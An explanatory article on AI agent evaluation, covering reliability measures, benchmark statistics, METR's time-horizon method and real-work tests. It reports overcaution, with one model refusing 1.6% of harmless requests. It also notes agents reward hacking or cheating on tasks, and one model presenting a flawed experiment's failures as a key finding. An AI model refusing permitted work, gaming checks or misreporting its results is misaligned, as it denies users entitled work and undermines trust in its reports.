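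The other was the airline part of τ-bench. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Faulty tasks can change a score a lot. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page lists a score of 51.6% for that model on all 50 tasks, while Princeton reports 67.7% on the 26 that Rabanser and colleagues used. If both figures come from the same runs, the model passed 34% of its attempts at the faulty tasks.

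The researchers planned to run every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, they made a fifth of tool calls fail at first, or changed details, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM". They also had GPT-4o rewrite the requests with typos, abbreviations and casual phrasing. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules.

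Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some runs but failed it on others. They tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents handled broken tools well. Rewording the request hurt some of them much more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different interpretation can lead an agent to run a different web search.

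Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but were not always better at telling which tasks they had failed. On τ-bench, most models' confidence predicted which tasks they had failed no better than chance. Rule violations became less common, and wrong charges or refunds remained the most frequent kind.

### o1 and GPT-5.5

Comparing two of OpenAI's models shows how much the result depends on the benchmark. Princeton's *Agent* pages have figures from February 2026 for o1, a model from December 2024, and from June 2026 for GPT-5.5, released that April.

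| | o1, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | o1, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.7% | 62.8% | 72.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

From o1 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA rose by 28 points while reliability rose by 0.07, and consistency fell. On τ-bench, reliability rose slightly more than accuracy. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 closed 43% of the gap between o1's accuracy and a perfect score, but only 25% of the gap in reliability. On τ-bench, it closed 26% of the gap in accuracy and 45% of the gap in reliability.

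The two sets of figures are only roughly comparable, because the researchers changed their methods in between. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula for outcome consistency mistakenly gave zero to any task with mixed results, even four successes out of five. o1's consistency would be higher under the corrected formula, so its lead over GPT-5.5 on GAIA is probably larger than the table shows, and GPT-5.5's lead on τ-bench is probably smaller. The researchers also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, and fixed a bug that had made every task with a spreadsheet fail.

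The newer τ-bench results also appear to come from three runs per task instead of five. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 60.3% is 47 successes in 78 attempts, or three attempts at each of the 26 tasks, and its outcome consistency also fits three runs. GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 out of 78. Fewer runs make an agent look more consistent because there are fewer chances for its results to differ. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score zero for outcome consistency, but it would average 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

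### Whether reliability really lags behind

Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability measures to be independent of accuracy, but the scores still correlate strongly with it. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92 when averaged over both benchmarks and about 0.76 on GAIA alone. Reliability varies less than accuracy, so an agent with 10 points more accuracy typically has only about 0.03 more reliability.

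Some of the relationship is built into the formulas. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its accuracy. Outcome consistency is harder to interpret because it is high both for agents that nearly always succeed and for agents that nearly always fail. The least accurate agent in the table on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA answered 12.9% of questions correctly but tied for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84. A model that goes from failing most tasks to solving half of them can therefore become less consistent while becoming more useful, which may explain part of the flat trend on GAIA.

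The researchers reply that measuring reliability becomes redundant only when accuracy is close to perfect. Until then, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the two 70% agents do. This is a good reason to measure reliability separately, but it doesn't show that a higher overall reliability score always means a better agent. On GAIA, one agent answered only 25.7% of the questions correctly but scored 0.82 on reliability, higher than GPT-5.5's 0.79.

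Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, particularly when they disagree. With 26 τ-bench tasks, the standard error of GPT-5.5's accuracy could be as large as 8 points, more than its lead over o1. Each benchmark used a single harness. OpenAI's models ran through the company's older Chat Completions interface, which does not carry their hidden reasoning from one call to the next. Similar models did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when they lost that reasoning. Some paraphrases may also have changed the task. In one of the paper's examples, a customer who would "like to depart after 11 AM" becomes one who wants "nothing before 11 AM", though this example comes from a stronger setting than the main results used.

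The first version of the study covered models released up to January 2026. The final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models. Princeton reports that the pattern stayed the same, and that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Neither version includes any of the leading models of late 2026.

In *New Paper*, a post about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how they might be wrong. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that reliability would stop mattering if accuracy got high enough, but they put that level at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work. Common measures of agents are far less demanding. The 80% time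 horizon, for example, allows one failure in five.

### How many tasks and how many runs

As with repeated AIME exams, extra runs average out the luck in an agent's attempts but not the luck in the choice of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu, who work at Microsoft, give a formula that separates the two. Suppose a benchmark has $M$ tasks drawn at random from some larger population, and an agent attempts each of them $N$ times. If $\rho$ is the agent's chance of success on a task, the variance of its average score is

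$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\rho)}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{NM}$$

The first term comes from differences between tasks and the second from luck in the individual runs.

In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu estimated a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which would make small differences between agents look real. If the total number of runs is fixed, testers usually get a smaller standard error by adding tasks and running each one fewer times. For tasks like the simulated ones, the formula gives a standard error of 6.8 points for 20 tasks with 20 runs each, but 3.5 points for 100 tasks with four runs each. Estimating pass^k still requires at least $k$ runs of every task.

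For a single task with success rate $p$, the variance of the pass^k estimate is

$$\sum_{r=0}^{k} w_r\,p^{2k-r} \;-\; p^{2k}$$

where $w_r$ is the chance that two groups of $k$ attempts, each chosen at random from the $n$ attempts, have exactly $r$ in common. With ten attempts and a success rate of 70%, the standard error of pass^3 is 0.22, so the estimate of 0.29 from earlier is almost useless on its own. Averaged over a hundred tasks, such estimates become informative.

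Milletarì and Kundu applied their method to Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks in five areas, with about 100 tasks in each. They compared the open model Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning. The average success rate rose in every area, with gains ranging from 4 points in retail to 14.5 in banking support. Pass@5 and pass@20 hardly changed, while the estimates of pass^k improved more. Training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, much as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Even in banking support, where the average rose most, the success rate fell on 28 tasks and rose on 69, though some of these changes will be noise.

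To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no failures. τ-bench and GAIA each have far fewer tasks than that.

### Easy questions, many times over

One way to look for unreliability in stronger models is to give them tasks they should never fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) does this with 544 short questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Models answer in a single turn without tools, so the exam tests the model alone, not an agent or its harness. The few benchmarks Kelly and colleagues found that tested repeated success included τ-bench and its 2025 successor, τ²-Bench, in which the simulated customer can also act on the system.

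The questions come in 136 families of four, each an original and three close variants, and each model answers every question six times. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that four attempts at each of the four variants all succeed, 16 in total. If $c_j$ of the six answers to variant $j$ are correct, a family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

One wrong answer out of 24 is enough to cut a family's score from 1 to 0.33.

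The full results cover 29 models at 52 settings. These five are from the 18 in the main comparison, each at its highest reasoning effort tested:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of 4 | All 4 | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
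| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability is rarely why leading models fail, because nearly every model solved at least one question in nearly every family. But that is a very weak test, since one success in 16 attempts over four different questions is enough to pass. GPT-6.2 Astra does seem to fail because it lacks the ability to answer certain questions reliably. Its chances of succeeding at least once in four attempts and of succeeding all four times differ by only 0.4 points, so its results hardly vary from run to run. It fails about 11 of the 544 questions almost every time, and those could account for nearly all the families it fails. It resembles the agent that always fails the same tasks, while GPT-6 Luna is much more erratic. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got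 right.

A language model classified about 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. More reasoning helped much less on vision questions. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Some failures were refusals rather than a lack of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of these harmless requests, which lowered its score by 4.4 points.

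The failure rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of older models got wrong. People also got 9.2% of the original questions wrong, even though Kelly and colleagues kept a family of questions only if at least three out of four people had solved its original. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 right.

The exam results give less support to the idea that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the single-attempt error rate roughly halved, from 14.3% to 6.6%, and so did the shortfall in family pass^4, from 50.3% to 26.3%. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the error rate fell by about a third and the family pass^4 shortfall fell by more than half.

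## How long a task an agent can complete alone

Success rates and reliability scores depend on which tasks a benchmark contains. An agent that passes 70% of ten-minute tasks gets the same score as one that passes 70% of week-long projects. The time horizon accounts for task size by measuring how long each task takes a human expert. METR, the non-profit that had maintainers review AI patches, uses the 50% horizon as its main figure. This is the task length at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time.

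*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure. It makes sense only if agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. They do on METR's tasks, where the time people took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, according to METR's summary of the paper (2025). METR suggests that agents often have the skills for the individual steps but struggle to carry out many of them in sequence.

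### From human times to a curve

METR starts with tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as answering a simple question about a programming language's syntax, take people a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives examples of much longer ones. Writing code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes a programmer about eight hours. Repairing the control software of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip takes about 30 hours. Every task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

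METR then pays professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that most tasks get about four human attempts.

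The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the $n$ successful completion times, which means multiplying them together and taking the $n$th root. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the human time is two hours. A fourth person who gave up after six hours would not count. METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

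METR next puts the model in a harness, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each test task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for reward hacking and check that the agent had enough tokens. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

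Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the expression in the large brackets is zero, so the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the agent's successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so a family of nine counts for as much as three unrelated tasks.

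Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours and $\beta = 0.6$. The curve then predicts success on 92% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 65% at eight-hour tasks and 35% at 32-hour tasks. To find the 80% horizon, one needs the value of $x$ for which $\sigma(x) = 0.8$, which is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$. Setting $\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$ equal to this and solving for $t$ gives

$$t_{80} = h \cdot 2^{-1.386/\beta}$$

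For this agent, that is $16 \times 2^{-2.31}$, or about 3.2 hours. A user who can accept one failure in five can therefore expect to hand over tasks about a fifth as long as the headline 16 hours.

The same calculation puts the 99% horizon at under five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons. The formula implies this if $\beta$ stays the same from model to model, because the 80% and 99% horizons are then fixed fractions of $h$.

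### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up fewer things and often write code in one go. An agent can also run for days without having a long horizon. If it did a thousand unrelated one-hour problems in a row, METR would treat that as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in METR's sense is one that is hard to split up, such as fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals another fault.

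An agent that has a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may still always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve also compares different tasks, so it can't show when in a run an agent is likely to fail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a longer task may be harder from the first minute. The first hour of an eight-hour task may therefore not be comparable to a one-hour task, and the falling curve doesn't necessarily show risk building up over time.

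METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person who is new to the project. Its participants start with only the instructions, while most professionals know their own code and remember earlier conversations about it. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced team member might finish much sooner.

METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can automate jobs. Most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential growth in other domains, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length.

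### From seven months to about four

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The calculation plots $\log_2 h$ against each model's release date and fits a straight line. If the doubling time is $d$ days, horizons grow in a year by a factor of

$$2^{365/d}$$

With METR's more exact doubling time of 196 days, the length of task an agent can complete alone grows by a factor of about 3.6 per year. Kwa and colleagues also tried fitting a constant increase per year and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but exponential growth fitted the data much better.

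METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the task set from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human time of 53 others, generally because descriptions were confusing, scoring programs had errors, or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

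These are some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Every new estimate in the table lies within the old interval, but the older model's estimate fell and the newer models' estimates rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which means growth of about sevenfold per year instead of fivefold. For models released since 2024, it dropped from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models.

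METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty. There is no official population of software tasks to sample randomly, so the measured speed of progress depends partly on which tasks METR includes. Agreement between the two versions is also not very strong confirmation, because *Within-task hazards of AI agents* counted 155 tasks and 1,707 runs that appear in both.

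At the same time, METR switched the software it uses to run the agents from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. The switch raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. These differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, and METR attributes most of the changes between versions to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

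### When agents solve the longest tasks

In February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic that month. Its time horizon was about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

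METR's measure has no ceiling, so its confidence intervals widen when the tasks become too easy. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few failures to base that estimate on.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how large the problem is. Suppose that all 31 of the long tasks take people eight hours each, and that $\beta$ is 0.6. An agent with a 12-hour horizon should solve about 59% of them. With only 31 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that success rate runs from about 41% to 76%, which corresponds to horizons of about 5 to 30 hours. The real interval was wider, partly because METR also has to estimate $\beta$ and because similar tasks don't provide independent evidence.

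METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. That figure apparently predates March 3, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers from becoming extreme. Such a penalty matters little when an agent has many successes and many failures. But when the agent solves nearly everything, a penalty that makes the curve too flat pushes its 50% point out to much longer tasks, where there is no data to check it against.

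In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive to time. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 per attempt, or $32,000 for the usual four. Experienced programmers might also have to leave their jobs to take part.

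### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, which the rest of the title says "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. It also includes more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker where the work required judgement.

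Horizons have continued to grow exponentially on tasks with a checkable result. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that they are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

It is imprecise to say that a model "can finish" tasks as long as its time horizon. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a 40-hour work week, the model fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. With $\beta = 0.6$, its 80% horizon would be about eight hours, or one working day.

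The reported figures agree reasonably well with METR's earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours when it came out in November 2025. Reaching 40 hours by September 2026, when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, takes just under three doublings in ten months, or about 3.4 months each. This check is rough because METR used different tasks for the two measurements.

METR's original plot showed task length doubling every seven months. The figure is given as four months in both news reports, which makes the pace look almost unchanged, but about four months is the later estimate for models released since 2023. The November figure of 3.6 months falls between METR's January estimates for models released since 2023 and since 2024. So growth in the past few years has clearly been faster than the average since 2019, but the November figure isn't evidence that it sped up again during 2026.

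Forecasts based on the older trend were too low. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the trend implied a best horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's own median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In April, Lee noted that a doubling every six or seven months would make week-long tasks possible in 2027.

If METR estimated most of the human times for its new tasks, as it did for the long tasks in version 1.1, the results depend heavily on how well people can guess how long a project takes. Comparisons between agents' horizons on the same tasks could then be clear even if the horizons' lengths in hours were doubtful.

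### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Under this assumption, going from two minutes to four adds as much difficulty as going from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on version 1.1, using results for 26 models on all 228 tasks.

They replaced $\log_2 t$ in the formula with a curve $f$ that the data could bend:

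$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$. The curve $f$ is a spline, made of several smooth pieces joined together, and it can never slope downwards. All the models share the same $f$ and $\beta$. METR had tried splines before, apparently with a separate one for each model, but those splines predicted results no better than a straight line. Sharing one curve lets the data from all 26 models help determine its shape.

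The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of its range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Within that stretch, tasks that took people much longer were hardly any harder for the models. Nguyen and Fithian therefore conclude that raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

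To see why, suppose difficulty rises by one point each time the time a human needs for a task doubles, except that the whole stretch from two to 30 minutes adds only one point. If a model with a two-minute horizon gains one point of ability, its horizon rises fifteenfold, to 30 minutes. Gaining another point only doubles the horizon, to one hour.

Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller version in which each task has its own hidden difficulty. The average difficulty depends on how long tasks take humans, but individual tasks and families of tasks can be easier or harder than that average. This matches METR's results for GPT-5, which always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others. Their statistical model also accounts for similar results across repeated runs of the same task, so six successes on one task count for less than one success on each of six tasks.

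Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by repeatedly fitting them to four fifths of the data and checking the predictions on the rest. Their methods predicted success better overall than a straight line. Their horizon estimates seemed most clearly better where they differed most from the straight line's. Even so, human time was a good guide to difficulty across the whole range of tasks, and they do not dispute the exponential growth.

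Their result mainly affects how to interpret progress in 2023 and 2024. Lee lists horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024). Most of that tenfold increase lies in the flat stretch, so the underlying improvement may have been modest. The increase also falls within the period METR used to estimate its 131-day doubling time.

The later growth can't be explained that way. The horizon grew by a factor of 18 from o1 (40 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (12 hours), in a range where the fitted curve is close to straight. That is just over four doublings in 14 months, or about 3.4 months each. Even if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was only 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, it doubled three times, at under five months each, which is still faster than the original seven-month trend.

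However, the curve relating human time to difficulty may not stay straight for tasks longer than those used to fit it. Nguyen and Fithian recommend rechecking this relationship whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks, and publishing plots of it alongside the time horizons. METR's November update includes an appendix of time horizon diagnostics.

### Errors in the human times

METR's formula also treats each human time as exactly known, although it may come from a handful of attempts or one expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026) carries this uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times, which widens the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. Errors in individual tasks partly cancel out, since some times are too long and others too short.

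Errors that affect all the tasks in the same direction are more serious. For example, METR's participants might be faster or slower overall than typical experts. ErnestScribbler calculates that an error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon of Opus 4.6 could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, even if the agent's performance were known exactly.

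METR may introduce such an error by leaving out failed human attempts. In the earlier example, three people finished in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gave up after six. Counting the fourth person's time as six hours, which is probably less than they needed, raises the geometric mean from 2 hours to 2.6. ErnestScribbler found that including failures raised horizons by 28–47%.

METR believes its human times are more likely to be too long, because its participants lacked the context that professionals have in their own jobs. The times can be too short for a typical newcomer, because they come only from successful attempts, and still be too long for someone who knows the project. The right number of hours depends on which of these people the agent would replace.

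This choice hardly affects doubling times. If every human time should be twice as long, every horizon also doubles, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations.

An error that grew with the length of the task would have more effect. ErnestScribbler raises one possibility that METR's published data can't settle, which is that stronger people attempted the harder tasks. The measured times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons would really be growing faster than METR reports. Suppose the correct human time is $c\,t^{\gamma}$, where $t$ is the measured time and $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Then

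$$\log_2 h_{\text{correct}} = \log_2 c + \gamma \log_2 h$$

The constant $c$ shifts all horizons equally, while $\gamma$ divides the doubling time. If one-minute tasks had accurate times but eight-hour tasks really took 16 hours, $\gamma$ would be about 1.11, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 3.2. Even a large error would therefore change the pace only slightly if it grew steadily with task length. If it affected only the longest tasks, it could distort the most recent part of the trend much more.

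If the same factor of 2.3 applies to the new tasks, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one work week could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, or about two working days to just over two weeks. That range is too wide for deciding which projects to hand over, and differences of 20% or 30% between two models' horizons mean very little. Forecasts are affected less because horizons double every 3.6 months, so a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress.

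## Whether test results carry over to real work

In most benchmark tasks, including most of those used to calculate METR's time horizons, the instructions and files contain everything the agent needs, and a program can check whether the result is right. Few jobs are like that. An analyst whose manager asks why sales fell last month has to know which of the company's databases is out of date, what the manager already suspects and what decision depends on the answer, and no program can confirm that the analyst's explanation is correct.

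*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives further reasons why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's effect on the economy. Benchmarks often compare new models with old ones rather than with people, and developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark.

Work without an automatic check is also more expensive to delegate. Suppose a job takes a person $T$ hours, and checking an agent's version takes $c$ hours. If the agent's version is acceptable with probability $p$, and the person redoes every version that isn't, delegating the job takes an average of

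$$c + (1-p)\,T$$

hours of the person's time. This is less than $T$ only if $c < pT$. For a ten-hour job and an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, delegating saves time only if the check takes less than four hours. Running a test suite might take minutes, but checking an analysis can mean doing most of it again. The same success rate can therefore be valuable in one job and useless in another.

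### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. Evaluators compare the agent's work with a human professional's work on the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

The best agent's rate was 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for several later models, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The percentages correspond to these numbers of projects:

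| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.2 is about 35% to 48%. Anthropic also listed about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so Fable 5.2's lead is much too large to be due to chance. Some of the earlier gains may have come from the scaffolding, which the Center for AI Safety strengthened for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

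About 46% of the early failures involved work below a professional standard, and about 36% involved incomplete or malformed files. An agent can avoid many of these file problems by opening its files before submitting them, which may be one reason the rate rose so quickly.

A project that falls slightly short of the professional's version counts as a complete failure, so an automation rate of 41% doesn't mean that the other 59% of projects were useless. Human freelancers wouldn't score 100% either. If a second freelancer of equal skill did every project and evaluators never called a tie, the second freelancer would win about half the time. The human level on the index is therefore probably between 50% and 100%, depending on how often evaluators judge two pieces of work equally good. METR had a similar problem with its software maintainers, who accepted only 68% of patches that people had written.

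A client still has to find out which projects the agent did well. Freelance work is also easier to hand over than most office work, because clients usually hire freelancers for jobs an outsider can do.

### Meeting two-thirds of the requirements

Epoch AI, the organization Hong, Burnham and Bye wrote for, tested models on work that depends more on inside knowledge. The tasks were ones its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded their work with the rubric items it would use for an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task.

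In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Yet Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it.

Work can meet most of a rubric and still be unusable. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A report like this could earn credit for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing clearly, but its main conclusion would be wrong, and the clear writing would make it more convincing. Averaging scores over rubric items doesn't reflect that, in research, a mistake in the set-up can make everything after it worthless.

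The items also differ in difficulty. Models could suggest promising research directions, but they had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. They did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. A model that scores 65% by meeting mostly the easy items may still be far from able to automate the work.

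The score understates the models' ability in one respect. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If ten tasks average 65% and an eleventh scores 100%, leaving out the eleventh lowers the average from 68% to 65%. The effect is small, but it would grow if Epoch kept removing tasks as soon as models could do them. The average might then stay flat for years while AI took over more of the work.

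Progress has still been quick. In an earlier trial in February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task.

### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, tested judgement more directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

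This result doesn't rule out a few borderline designs, since a design can fall short of being useful without being worthless. It also depends on demanding judges. METR's researchers design evaluations professionally, know which ideas they have already tried, and might reject many first drafts from their own colleagues. The philosophy task at least has a human comparison, but people often disagree about philosophical arguments, so a model can also lose points for having different standards from the people who set the reference scores.

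METR had seen a similar weakness in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model generally did better than an early version of its predecessor, and it solved some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated. But on a separate open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information (METR, 2026). In an ordinary benchmark, the task's author has already made both choices.

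A likely explanation is that verifiable rewards are hard to provide for such choices. A good research direction may take months to produce results, and even then it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the choice. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on Princeton's reliability study, told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks were unsurprising. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks but thinks much more work is needed.

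### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

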